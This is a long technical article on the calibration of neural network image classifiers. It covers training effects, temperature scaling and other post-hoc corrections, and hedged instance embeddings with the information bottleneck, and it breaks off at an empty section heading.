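Guo and colleagues observed this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet variant on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test NLL dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, test NLL rose again while test error fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who keeps the most accurate version of the network therefore keeps one with worse probabilities. Stretching the logits explains the rise in NLL better than the fall in error. It cannot change which class the network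 picks, so the later training must also have improved how the network separates the classes.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, put forward a more general account by measuring calibration on the training images as well as the test images. Their networks were almost always well calibrated on the training images, even when they still got many of them wrong. Test calibration was often worse, but the difference stayed within a limit:

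$$|\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}| \;\le\; |\text{TestError} - \text{TrainError}|$$

Since the training ECE was close to zero, the test ECE could not exceed the gap between the test and training error rates. A network with similar error rates on both sets should therefore be well calibrated.

One experiment followed a network learning to tell cars from trucks by training repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its test ECE was below 0.05 while its test error was above 20%. Later, it gave most of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9. Its training error and training ECE approached zero, and its test ECE approached its test error. Such training must end this way, because a network that is 100% confident in every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate. A second network received new images on every pass, from a pool of 5 million synthetic pictures, and its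 calibration error stayed low throughout.

This account fits the small networks of 2005 and the benefit of weight decay. If it is right, more data or stronger regularization should reduce overconfidence. But Carrell and colleagues tested it without pretraining or altered copies of the training images, both of which are now common, and they acknowledge that neither regularity always holds. The inequality is only an upper limit, so two networks with the same gap in error can have different calibration errors.

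### The networks of 2021

By 2021, some of the most accurate image classifiers were also well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues collected calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families and concluded that accurate modern networks were no longer generally poorly calibrated. On ImageNet, two of the best-calibrated families were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Both divide an image into patches, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNet slide filters across it. ViT processes the patches with a design first developed for language, and MLP-Mixer uses simpler layers.

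In most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the effect was small compared with the gain in accuracy. Of two ViTs compared, the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. Size therefore could not explain why some families were better calibrated than others at the same accuracy.

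The amount of pretraining data did not explain it either. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it on the task of interest. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of pretrained ResNets, that had learned from 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. The ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for one model and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one, with no clear trend. They measured these ECEs after temperature scaling, which corrects average over- or underconfidence, so the figures describe only the calibration error that remains.

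Longer pretraining of the larger BiT model cut its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.019 to 0.028. This resembles the trade-off that Guo and colleagues saw late in training.

### Architecture or training

Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture was the main remaining explanation, since the two best-calibrated families were not convolutional. Some of their own results point towards training instead. SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained on images without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL is a related network trained on the hashtags of social media pictures. All of these networks are convolutional, but SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL tended to be worse calibrated for their accuracy than ResNets trained on ordinary labels.

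Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, provided a more direct test by including ConvNeXt. This convolutional network borrows many design choices and much of its training recipe from transformers, but not their central component, self-attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other. They compared it with ViT, BiT and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. A selection of their results on ImageNet shows no clear division between the two types:

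| Network | Type | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | 0.014 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 0.018 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3% | 0.023 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 0.029 |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0% | 0.035 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 0.055 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 0.084 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2% | 0.094 |

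The ViTs were the best calibrated. The two Swin transformers had several times the ViTs' calibration error and were worse calibrated than both ConvNeXts, so being a transformer is not enough to make a network well calibrated.

The preparation of the test images also affected the results. Pinto and colleagues first resized and cropped the images in the same way for every network, then repeated the test with the settings that a widely used software library recommends for each one. With the recommended settings, the smallest BiT's ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.016 and its accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, while the results for ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin barely changed. Using only the first settings would have made older convolutional networks such as BiT look worse than they were.

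Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet lowered ConvNeXt-L's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.039 to 0.023 but raised Swin-B's from 0.051 to 0.085.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021), an earlier study of small transformers, also found no consistent advantage when it compared one with a ResNet of almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the transformer's ECE was 0.079 and the ResNet's was 0.027. On CIFAR-100, the transformer did better, with 0.057 against 0.127. In most bins, the transformers were right more often than their confidence implied, so they were mainly underconfident.

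These results make architecture alone a poor explanation, but they do not prove that the training recipe is responsible, because pretrained networks differ in architecture, data, training length and regularization all at once. Carrell and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training convolutional and non-convolutional networks from scratch on the same images. Their upper bound on calibration error held for both types.

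### Training choices that lower confidence

Label smoothing is one part of the recipe with a well-understood effect on confidence. Normally the target for a photograph of a bag is a probability of 1 for "bag" and 0 for everything else. Label smoothing moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{target for the true class} = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad \text{target for each other class} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

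With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets for the bag become 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03. The loss on that photograph is now lowest at a confidence of 0.93, so training no longer pushes the network's confidence towards 1. But if the network is right about 99% of such photographs, a confidence of 0.93 is too low.

Minderer and colleagues found this side effect in practice. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their detailed comparison trained with label smoothing, and the only one that was strongly underconfident. When they trained networks with different amounts of smoothing, the smoothed networks at first appeared to be the best calibrated, but after temperature scaling the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE. They concluded that label smoothing lowers confidence across the board without matching it to accuracy, and recommended training without it and correcting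 the confidence afterwards. Engineers may still use label smoothing because it can improve accuracy.

Mixup changes the images as well as the targets. It trains the network on blends of two photographs, so a blend of 70% bag and 30% pedestrian has a target of 0.7 for "bag" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The loss is high if the network assigns 99% to either class. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that mixup improved calibration. The test photographs are not blends, though, so the network may split its confidence between classes even when an image is clear.

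Focal loss changes the loss function itself. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class, focal loss multiplies the usual penalty by a factor that shrinks as $p$ grows:

$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues proposed using focal loss to calibrate networks. With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.9 contributes only 1% of its cross-entropy loss. Raising the probability to 0.99 then reduces the loss very little, which weakens the mechanism Guo and colleagues described.

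Unlike NLL, focal loss is not a proper score. Suppose that in a problem with two classes, 80% of the images that look a certain way are bags. NLL is lowest on average if the network outputs a probability of 0.8 for "bag", but focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.63. Focal loss can still improve calibration in a network that would otherwise be overconfident, because it lowers confidence and so partly cancels the effect of overfitting. How well the two effects cancel depends on how much the network overfits, so a setting that suits one network may make another underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) found that many existing calibration techniques overshoot and make underconfidence worse.

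### Recent classifiers are often underconfident

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* also found that many leading image classifiers, including ViT and its variants, tended to be underconfident to begin with. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examined this reversal in more detail, comparing three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three it calls current-generation (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA). All three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

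The newer networks were more accurate than the older ones but had higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt's confidence was too low at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016, slightly below ViT's 0.021 after the same correction. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore a general shift in confidence, which is the easiest kind to correct.

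Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine, where caution is often better than false certainty. But underconfidence can also make the car in the earlier example brake needlessly, since it brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. If its network assigns obvious bags a confidence of only 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes, the car will brake for almost every bag.

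Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence, but did not test them. The size of the pretraining dataset probably does not fully explain it, because their ViT was also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. Softer training targets would produce this pattern, but confirming that they caused it would require training the same network with and without them.

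The results for ConvNeXt also conflict. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.029 for ConvNeXt-B, about a third of the 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues report for a network of the same name. Both teams took their networks from the same software library, and both describe pretraining on the larger ImageNet followed by fine-tuning on the standard one. The choice of bins probably does not explain the difference, since Pinto and colleagues got almost the same value from a second version of ECE. The two teams may have used different weights, as their accuracies differ slightly for ConvNeXt (85.5% and 86.2%) and by nearly four points for ViT-B/16. Whatever the cause, knowing a network's architecture is not enough to predict how well calibrated it will be. ConvNeXt dates from 2022, so these results may not apply to newer classifiers.

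The ordering changed again on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the networks on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four types of image. They suggest that convolution suits the local patterns in standardized medical images. A good result on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network will be well calibrated in a hospital, even after fine-tuning on the kind of images the hospital uses.

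Foundation models, large pretrained networks that engineers adapt to many tasks, also have calibration problems. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of pretrained network and adaptation method for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes. The networks included DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with text. A correction after training lowered the ECE of all nine, so each had been miscalibrated to some degree.

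CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Minderer and colleagues found that it was well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet without fine-tuning. Engineers often improve its accuracy on a particular set of classes by prompt tuning, which adjusts the numerical representation of the descriptions. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that this makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Adding two terms to the loss reduced both errors. One term separates the scores of different classes, and the other preserves the relations between classes that CLIP had already learned.

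*M-PFT* (2026) attributes the underconfidence to class embeddings that end up too close together, which makes it hard for any one class to get a high probability. Pushing them apart lowered the average ECE on the tuned classes from 0.045 to 0.039 across ten image collections. Calibration error could be much larger on new classes, where one popular tuning method, CoOp, had an ECE of 0.126, compared with 0.044 for CLIP without tuning.

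## Correcting confidence after training

Engineers can often fix a trained network's confidence without changing its weights. Recalibration, or post-hoc calibration, adds a small function that turns the network's outputs into better probabilities. The engineer fits this function on held-out data, meaning labelled images that the network did not learn from. The training images are unsuitable because an overfitted network gets nearly all of them right, so its high confidence looks justified on them.

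### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. Suppose the logits for a roadside shape are 4 for "bag", 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cone". At $T = 1$ the network gives "bag" a probability of 0.87 and "pedestrian" 0.12. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.24. The order of the logits is the same at any temperature, so the top answer and the network's accuracy don't change.

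The engineer picks the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the held-out data. Suppose every held-out image had the logits above, and 66.5% showed bags, 24.5% pedestrians and 9% cones. The average NLL would be 0.99 at $T = 1$, 0.83 at $T = 2$ and 0.89 at $T = 4$. The minimum is at $T = 2$, where the probabilities match the true proportions. Real images have different logits, so the fitted temperature is a compromise between them.

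Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling as a correction for neural networks, found the best temperature in about ten steps of a standard search, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the NLL has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen by luck when the held-out set is small, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the correction pushes every confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy, though this also prevents correcting an underconfident network.

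According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox fitted the same number in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. A fitted value of 1 meant the forecasts needed no stretching or shrinking. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

### Corrections with more parameters

Platt scaling, published in 1999, is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a shape is a pedestrian. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and converts the logit $z$ into

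$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

With $b = 0$, Platt scaling is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. Temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't help when only 30% of the shapes a detector scores at 0.5 are pedestrians. Platt scaling can shift that 0.5 to 0.3 by setting $b$ to about −0.85.

Histogram binning assumes no particular shape for the error. It sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed in its bin. For the camera network tested earlier, it would change a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88 and 0.75 to 0.70, and leave 0.55 unchanged. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the bin boundaries from the data, and the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises. If four equally large groups, in order of rising probability, contained 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% pedestrians, it would merge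 the middle two and assign them both 65%.

Engineers usually extend these two methods to many classes by correcting each class separately and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. This can change the network's answer. For example, if the network gives a shape 0.50 for "bag" and 0.40 for "pedestrian", and the corrections turn these into 0.42 and 0.45, the answer switches to "pedestrian".

Matrix scaling instead replaces the list of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a square table of numbers and $b$ is a list of shifts. Each corrected logit can then depend on every original one. With 100 classes, this requires fitting 10,100 numbers. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of $W$, which gives each class its own scale and shift and leaves 200 numbers to fit. It can correct errors that differ between classes, which a single temperature cannot (*probly*, 2026).

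### Why one number beat thousands

Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on 15 combinations of network and image collection. Some of their expected calibration errors (ECE) were:

| Images and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
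| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | no result | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| 196 car types, ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 0.043 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 cases and was within 0.007 of the best method in the other five. On four text classification tasks, it performed about as well as the other methods, though at least one of them did better on each task.

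The result for vector scaling explains much of this success. The method could learn a different scale for every class, but the scales it learned were almost identical, making it nearly the same as temperature scaling. Most of the calibration error in these networks was therefore a uniform excess of confidence, which a single number can remove.

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it could have matched its results, but it did badly because it overfitted the held-out images. On CIFAR-100 it had to learn 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images, and it made calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it had 110 parameters to learn, and 5,000 images were enough for it to work well.

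The binning methods also make the network less accurate, which ECE doesn't measure. Histogram binning lowered the ImageNet network's ECE from 0.055 to 0.044 but raised its error rate from 22% to 48%, because correcting 1,000 classes separately changed so many answers. Isotonic regression raised the error rate only to 23%.

### Richer corrections without overfitting

The failure of matrix scaling in 2017 does not prove that a single number is the best correction, because overfitting can be limited. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) first applies temperature scaling, then fits a matrix with penalties for departing from temperature scaling. The penalties are stronger when there are more numbers to fit and weaker when there are more held-out images, so the correction stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data.

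They also give a theoretical reason to want a richer correction. Suppose the data form two bell-shaped clusters with different spreads, and a linear classifier separates them. Even then, the exact correction depends on both the logit and its square, but neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling has a squared term.

How much structured matrix scaling improves on temperature scaling depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the NLL of a 110-layer ResNet by 0.602, and structured matrix scaling reduced it by 0.608. Across the four deep networks tested on these images, temperature scaling alone achieved 94% to 99% of the improvement from structured matrix scaling. For the older five-layer LeNet, it achieved about half (0.134 out of 0.273). These figures support the view that the main calibration error in deep networks of that period was uniform overconfidence.

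Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, tested dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly on tabular data, with 41 on images. They ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score. A correction cannot add information about which class is right, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and the score also penalizes methods that discard information. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average for problems with more than two classes, and it beat about 95% of its competitors in the 20 image experiments with a moderate number of classes. Ordinary matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling across the benchmarks. Binning methods did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score.

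This ranking is based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so it is consistent with the small gains on CIFAR-100. It also uses the whole list of probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues measured only the top answer. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the order could change under that weaker standard. There is more reason to use the richer method in a car that needs the right probability for "pedestrian" when the top answer is "bag".

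The results of temperature scaling also depend on its implementation. Berta and colleagues found that the original code sometimes stopped before reaching the best temperature. In 1,365 experiments with tabular data, that code raised the Brier score by 0.011 on average, while a better implementation lowered it by 0.002. The original code has since been fixed, but earlier comparisons that relied on it may have made temperature scaling look worse than it is.

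### What a single temperature cannot correct

A temperature scales all the logits together, so it can't fix one level of confidence without affecting the others. If each of the camera network's answers is treated as a two-way question of right or wrong, the best temperature is about 1.45, which changes the confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.88, 0.68 and 0.53. This removes the overconfidence at the top but makes the lowest level, which was exactly right before, slightly too low.

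Errors in opposite directions are a bigger problem for temperature scaling. If a camera network is underconfident in daylight and equally overconfident at dusk, its confidence is right on average, so the fitted temperature is 1 and both errors remain. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as those the network will process in use. A temperature fitted in daylight may therefore fail if most of the driving is at dusk.

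In a problem with two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so AUROC does not change. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from a system that refers its most uncertain pixels to a human. The fitted temperatures were 1.19 and 1.35 for two ways of estimating uncertainty, which indicates mild overconfidence, but the correction did not improve the choice of pixels to refer.

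With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has logits (2, 1, −10) and another has logits (2, 0, 0). Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the network's confidence from 0.73 to 0.62 on the first image and from 0.79 to 0.58 on the second, which reverses their order. The second image's confidence falls further because it has two rival classes that both gain probability. This reordering is a side effect, since the engineer fits the temperature to improve the probabilities, not the ranking.

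### Temperatures that vary

In 2021, Frenkel and Goldberger proposed using a separate temperature for each class instead of one for all classes, choosing the values that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data. This could help if a network is overconfident about bags but not about pedestrians. However, ECE is not a proper score, so the fitted temperatures may reflect quirks of the binning.

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, object that a single temperature above 1 lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Their method predicts a separate temperature from each image, so it can raise some confidences and lower others. They report that this also improved the overall ECE of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet.

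*Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (2025) describes two scaling methods for networks that make a prediction for every pixel. Local temperature scaling uses a small second network to choose a temperature for each pixel. Selective scaling trains a classifier to detect the main network's mistakes and lowers confidence only where it finds one. These methods can change which inputs receive the lowest confidence, even in a two-class problem, without changing the predicted classes. But both depend on a second model that can make mistakes, since it has to learn from limited data when the first model is likely to be wrong.

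Mattei and Loureiro prove that some complication of this kind is unavoidable. A matrix correction $Wz + b$ preserves the top answer for every possible list of logits only if it has the form

$$Wz + b = \frac{z}{T} + c(z)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $c(z)\,\mathbf{1}$ adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax ignores that shared amount, so what remains is temperature scaling. Any more flexible correction must either risk changing some answers or be nonlinear, as it is when the temperature depends on the input.

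For this reason, they recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. But the theorem does not show that other matrices change many answers in practice. In Guo and colleagues' tests, vector scaling changed the error rate by less than half a percentage point on most of the image collections, and sometimes lowered it.

Mattei and Loureiro also describe how temperature scaling changes a single prediction. Entropy measures a prediction's uncertainty by how evenly its probabilities are spread over the classes, and it rises with the temperature. To reach a given entropy, temperature scaling changes the network's original probabilities as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This doesn't determine which entropy is right for a particular image, and Mattei and Loureiro say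 it is still an open question why one shared temperature works so well.

### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Expectation consistency keeps the single temperature but chooses it differently. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, pick the $T$ at which the average confidence on the held-out data equals the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, p_k(x_i; T) = \text{accuracy}$$

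Average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises, so a simple search finds the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. The camera network has an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.76. Under the same two-way treatment as before, expectation consistency gives a temperature of about 1.39, close to the 1.45 from minimizing NLL.

The two methods were also close on real images. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they gave temperatures of 1.79 and 1.73 and reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.022 and 0.026, with expectation consistency giving the slightly lower ECE. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, their ECEs never differed by more than 0.005. But on artificial problems where the true class probabilities did not follow the curve that softmax assumes, the temperatures differed by up to about 30%, and expectation consistency gave the lower calibration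 error.

But matching the averages is a weak requirement. The earlier network whose errors at confidences 0.7 and 0.9 cancelled out already meets it, so expectation consistency would leave that network unchanged. Minimizing NLL would at least bring the two confidence levels closer, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

### Tuning for accuracy first

If recalibration can correct a network's confidence after training, engineers can choose settings such as weight decay based on accuracy alone.

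Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed this choice in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, trained to separate two classes. Choosing the strength of regularization for the lowest error rate made the network consistently overconfident, while choosing it for the lowest loss gave better calibration but more errors. After temperature scaling, the two versions were almost equally well calibrated, with a remaining gap of about 0.1 percentage points at a confidence of 0.75, and the version tuned for accuracy kept its lower error rate.

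A Bayesian method that averages over many possible weights was still slightly better calibrated, but it made more errors than the network tuned for accuracy. Averaging over weights can also take a great deal of computation in a large network. The analysis assumes bell-shaped data and a first layer that is not trained, whereas much of a deep network's accuracy comes from the features it learns. Within those limits, the analysis supports Minderer and colleagues' advice on label smoothing.

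## How hedged instance embeddings work and what their authors found

Recalibration can change how a system converts the distance between two embeddings into a probability, but it cannot distinguish images that the network maps to the same point. If a clean "17" and a half-covered image that could be a 17 or a 47 share a point, any recalibration gives both the same match probability with every other image. The hedged instance embedding (HIB) of Oh and colleagues avoids this by having the network output a distribution for each image instead of a point.

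### From distance to match probability

Engineers train embedding networks on pairs of images labelled as matching or not matching. The standard contrastive loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart to at least a chosen margin. This arranges the images usefully, but a distance of, say, 1.3 does not correspond to any particular probability of a match.

HIB uses a soft contrastive loss, which first converts the distance between two points $z_1$ and $z_2$ into a probability:

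$$p(m \mid z_1, z_2) = \sigma\bigl(-a\,\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss is then the NLL of the label, which is $-\log p$ for a matching pair and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other pair. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ along with the network's weights. The match probability is one half at a distance of $b/a$, and a larger $a$ makes it fall more sharply around that distance. With $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, it falls like this:

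| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 0.9975 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.0025 |

This is the Platt scaling curve with the distance in place of the logit, but HIB learns $a$ and $b$ from the training pairs rather than from held-out data. An overfitted embedding network can therefore give overconfident match probabilities, just as an overfitted classifier can.

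Suppose the clean 17s and the clean 47s form two tight clusters 4 apart, and an image that looks like the half-covered one is equally likely to be a 17 or a 47. The correct match probability is then 0.5 with either a clean 17 or a clean 47. If the network puts the half-covered image on the 17 cluster, the system gives a match probability of 0.9975 with a clean 17 and 0.0025 with a clean 47, so it is overconfident about both.

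A point midway between the clusters is 2 away from each, so it gets the correct match probability of 0.5 with both. But it is at distance 0 from itself, so it matches itself with probability 0.9975, as a clean image does, and nothing in the embedding shows that it is more doubtful. A second half-covered image of the same kind would land on the same midpoint, and the system would report a match probability of 0.9975 for the pair, even though two such images show the same number only half the time.

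### A distribution for each image

In the simplest version of HIB, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of the embedding, which together define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. A two-dimensional embedding therefore takes four numbers per image instead of two. The network outputs no correlations between dimensions (a diagonal covariance), so the distribution can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt. A second version outputs a mixture of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and variance.

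To compare two images, HIB draws $K$ samples from each distribution and averages the match probability over all pairs of samples:

$$p(m \mid x_1, x_2) \approx \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma\bigl(-a\,\lVert z_1^{(i)} - z_2^{(j)} \rVert + b\bigr)$$

Oh and colleagues used $K = 8$, which gives 64 pairs. To let training adjust the distribution, HIB computes each sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number from a fixed Gaussian, a method called the reparameterization trick. Because the random number does not depend on the weights, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the mean or standard deviation would change the loss.

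A mixture can represent the half-covered image by putting half of its mass on each cluster. When this image is compared with a clean 17, half of the sampled pairs are at distance 0 and half are at distance 4, so the match probability is (0.9975 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a clean 47. A second half-covered image gives the same result, because two independent samples fall on the same cluster half the time. All three probabilities are correct, whereas representing the image by the midpoint makes the last one badly wrong.

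Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If five of the eight happen to fall on the 17 cluster, the estimated match probability with a clean 17 is 0.62 instead of 0.5. Averaging over 64 pairs doesn't help in this case, because the clean image's eight samples are all in nearly the same place. Drawing four samples from each half of the mixture would remove this source of error.

A single Gaussian is less suited to "17 or 47" because it also has to cover the space between the clusters. In one dimension, for example, a Gaussian centred midway between the clusters with a standard deviation of 2 has a match probability of about 0.47 with either clean number, which is close to correct. But if a third number had its cluster at the midpoint, its match probability would be about 0.66, higher than for either plausible answer.

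A single Gaussian therefore works best if the network places easily confused numbers next to each other. For example, when the left-hand digit of "17" is completely covered, the number could be 07, 17, 27 and so on up to 97. If these lie in a row along one axis, a Gaussian stretched along that axis covers them and few others. Oh and colleagues report that training with distributions produced a more structured embedding than training with points.

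### The information bottleneck

With only a prediction loss, the network could shrink every variance to almost zero and revert to a point embedding. HIB therefore adds a penalty from the variational information bottleneck, a method that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues developed for classifiers in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016).

The information bottleneck is an older idea, first proposed by Tishby and colleagues in 1999. It looks for a representation $Z$ that contains as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else in the input $X$:

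$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits. An image of a digit contains far more information than that, including the slant and thickness of every stroke, and most of it is irrelevant to the label. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for keeping such details.

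Neither quantity is practical to compute for a deep network, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds. The first becomes the ordinary prediction loss, and the second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each image's distribution and a fixed reference, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. If every image had the reference distribution, a sample would reveal nothing about which image it came from, and the KL penalty would be zero. The more an image's distribution differs from the reference, the more a sample can reveal.

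In HIB, the input is a pair of images and the label is whether they match, so the loss has one prediction term and two penalties:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\bigl[\log p(m \mid z_1, z_2)\bigr] + \beta\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p(z_1 \mid x_1)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr) + \text{KL}\bigl(p(z_2 \mid x_2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In this formula, $m$ stands for the true label of the pair. For a single Gaussian, the penalty in each dimension depends on the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$:

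$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\bigr)$$

When the mean is 0, the penalty is 0 for a standard deviation of 1, about 1.8 for 0.1 and about 4.1 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the distribution shrinks to a point. It also grows as the mean moves away from the origin, which fixes the scale of the embedding. Without the penalty, the network could double every distance and halve $a$ without changing any match probability.

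Oh and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to the loss, while a match probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The penalty can therefore determine the spread only where changing it barely affects the predictions.

Alemi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with other values of $\beta$ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As $\beta$ approached zero, the variances shrank towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic. It also overfitted, making more errors on test images than on training images. When $\beta$ rose above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply, because the representation held fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. Values in between gave the best results. At $\beta = 0.001$, the network misclassified 1.13% of the test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network.

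When they limited the representation to two dimensions, they could plot each image's distribution as an ellipse. As $\beta$ increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between images, until the classes overlapped and finally collapsed together.

The best value of $\beta$ depends on the task. On ImageNet, $\beta = 0.01$ gave 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits of information per image, while $\beta = 0$ gave 78.87% with over 10,000 bits. The pretrained network that supplied the image features for both was slightly more accurate, at 80.4%. HIB's value of 0.0001 is not directly comparable with either, partly because a match label contains at most one bit.

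### Averaging logarithms and averaging probabilities

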